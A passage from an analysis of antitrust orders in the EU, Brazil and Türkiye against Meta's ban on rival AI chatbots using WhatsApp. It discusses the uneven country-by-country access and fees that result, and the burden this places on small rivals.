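| European Commission | Refusal of access, through the ban and then the fee | Order of 9 June 2026 | Access on the terms before 15 October 2025 | Free |
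| Brazil (CADE) | Exclusion of rivals by a dominant company | Order of 12 January 2026, upheld 4 March | Suspension of the ban and of any terms with similar effects | Reported $0.0625 per service message |
| Türkiye | Integration of Meta AI and exclusion of rivals | Order of 14 May 2026 | Access without practical or economic obstacles | Free |
| Elsewhere | No known order | – | – | No access |

Meta's rule makes access depend on the country code of the user's phone number. A startup in Lisbon can answer a user with a Turkish number for free and one with a Brazilian number for about six cents, but it may not answer one with an Argentine number. The authorities' orders explain most of these differences. Technical costs can hardly explain them, because all three users have the same app and the startup replies through the same API.

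The rule also weakens Meta's argument about technical strain. Meta now carries rivals' messages for free in 31 countries and for a fee in one of WhatsApp's largest markets. It could reply that it can cope only because the ban keeps chatbots out everywhere else. An authority would need traffic data from before and after each reopening to test that claim, and Meta has not published such data.

It is harder to explain why Meta introduced a fee in Brazil but not in Türkiye. Both authorities tried to stop Meta from excluding rivals by means other than the ban, so the wording of their orders explains only part of the difference. The size of the penalties may matter more, and Meta may disagree with CADE about what the order allows. The Italian case at least suggests that if an authority suspends a ban without mentioning price, Meta will probably charge a fee.

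Meta is entitled to obey each country's law only in that country, as many international companies do, but this puts small rivals at a disadvantage. Elcano took part in the Italian case and complained separately in Brazil, and it would need another order for every further market. Meta can defend one global policy with the same lawyers and documents, and it keeps the ban wherever nobody has the money or legal power to challenge it. In April, CADE's tribunal recommended that its officials cooperate with other authorities investigating the same conduct, which could at least give the next authority some evidence to start with.
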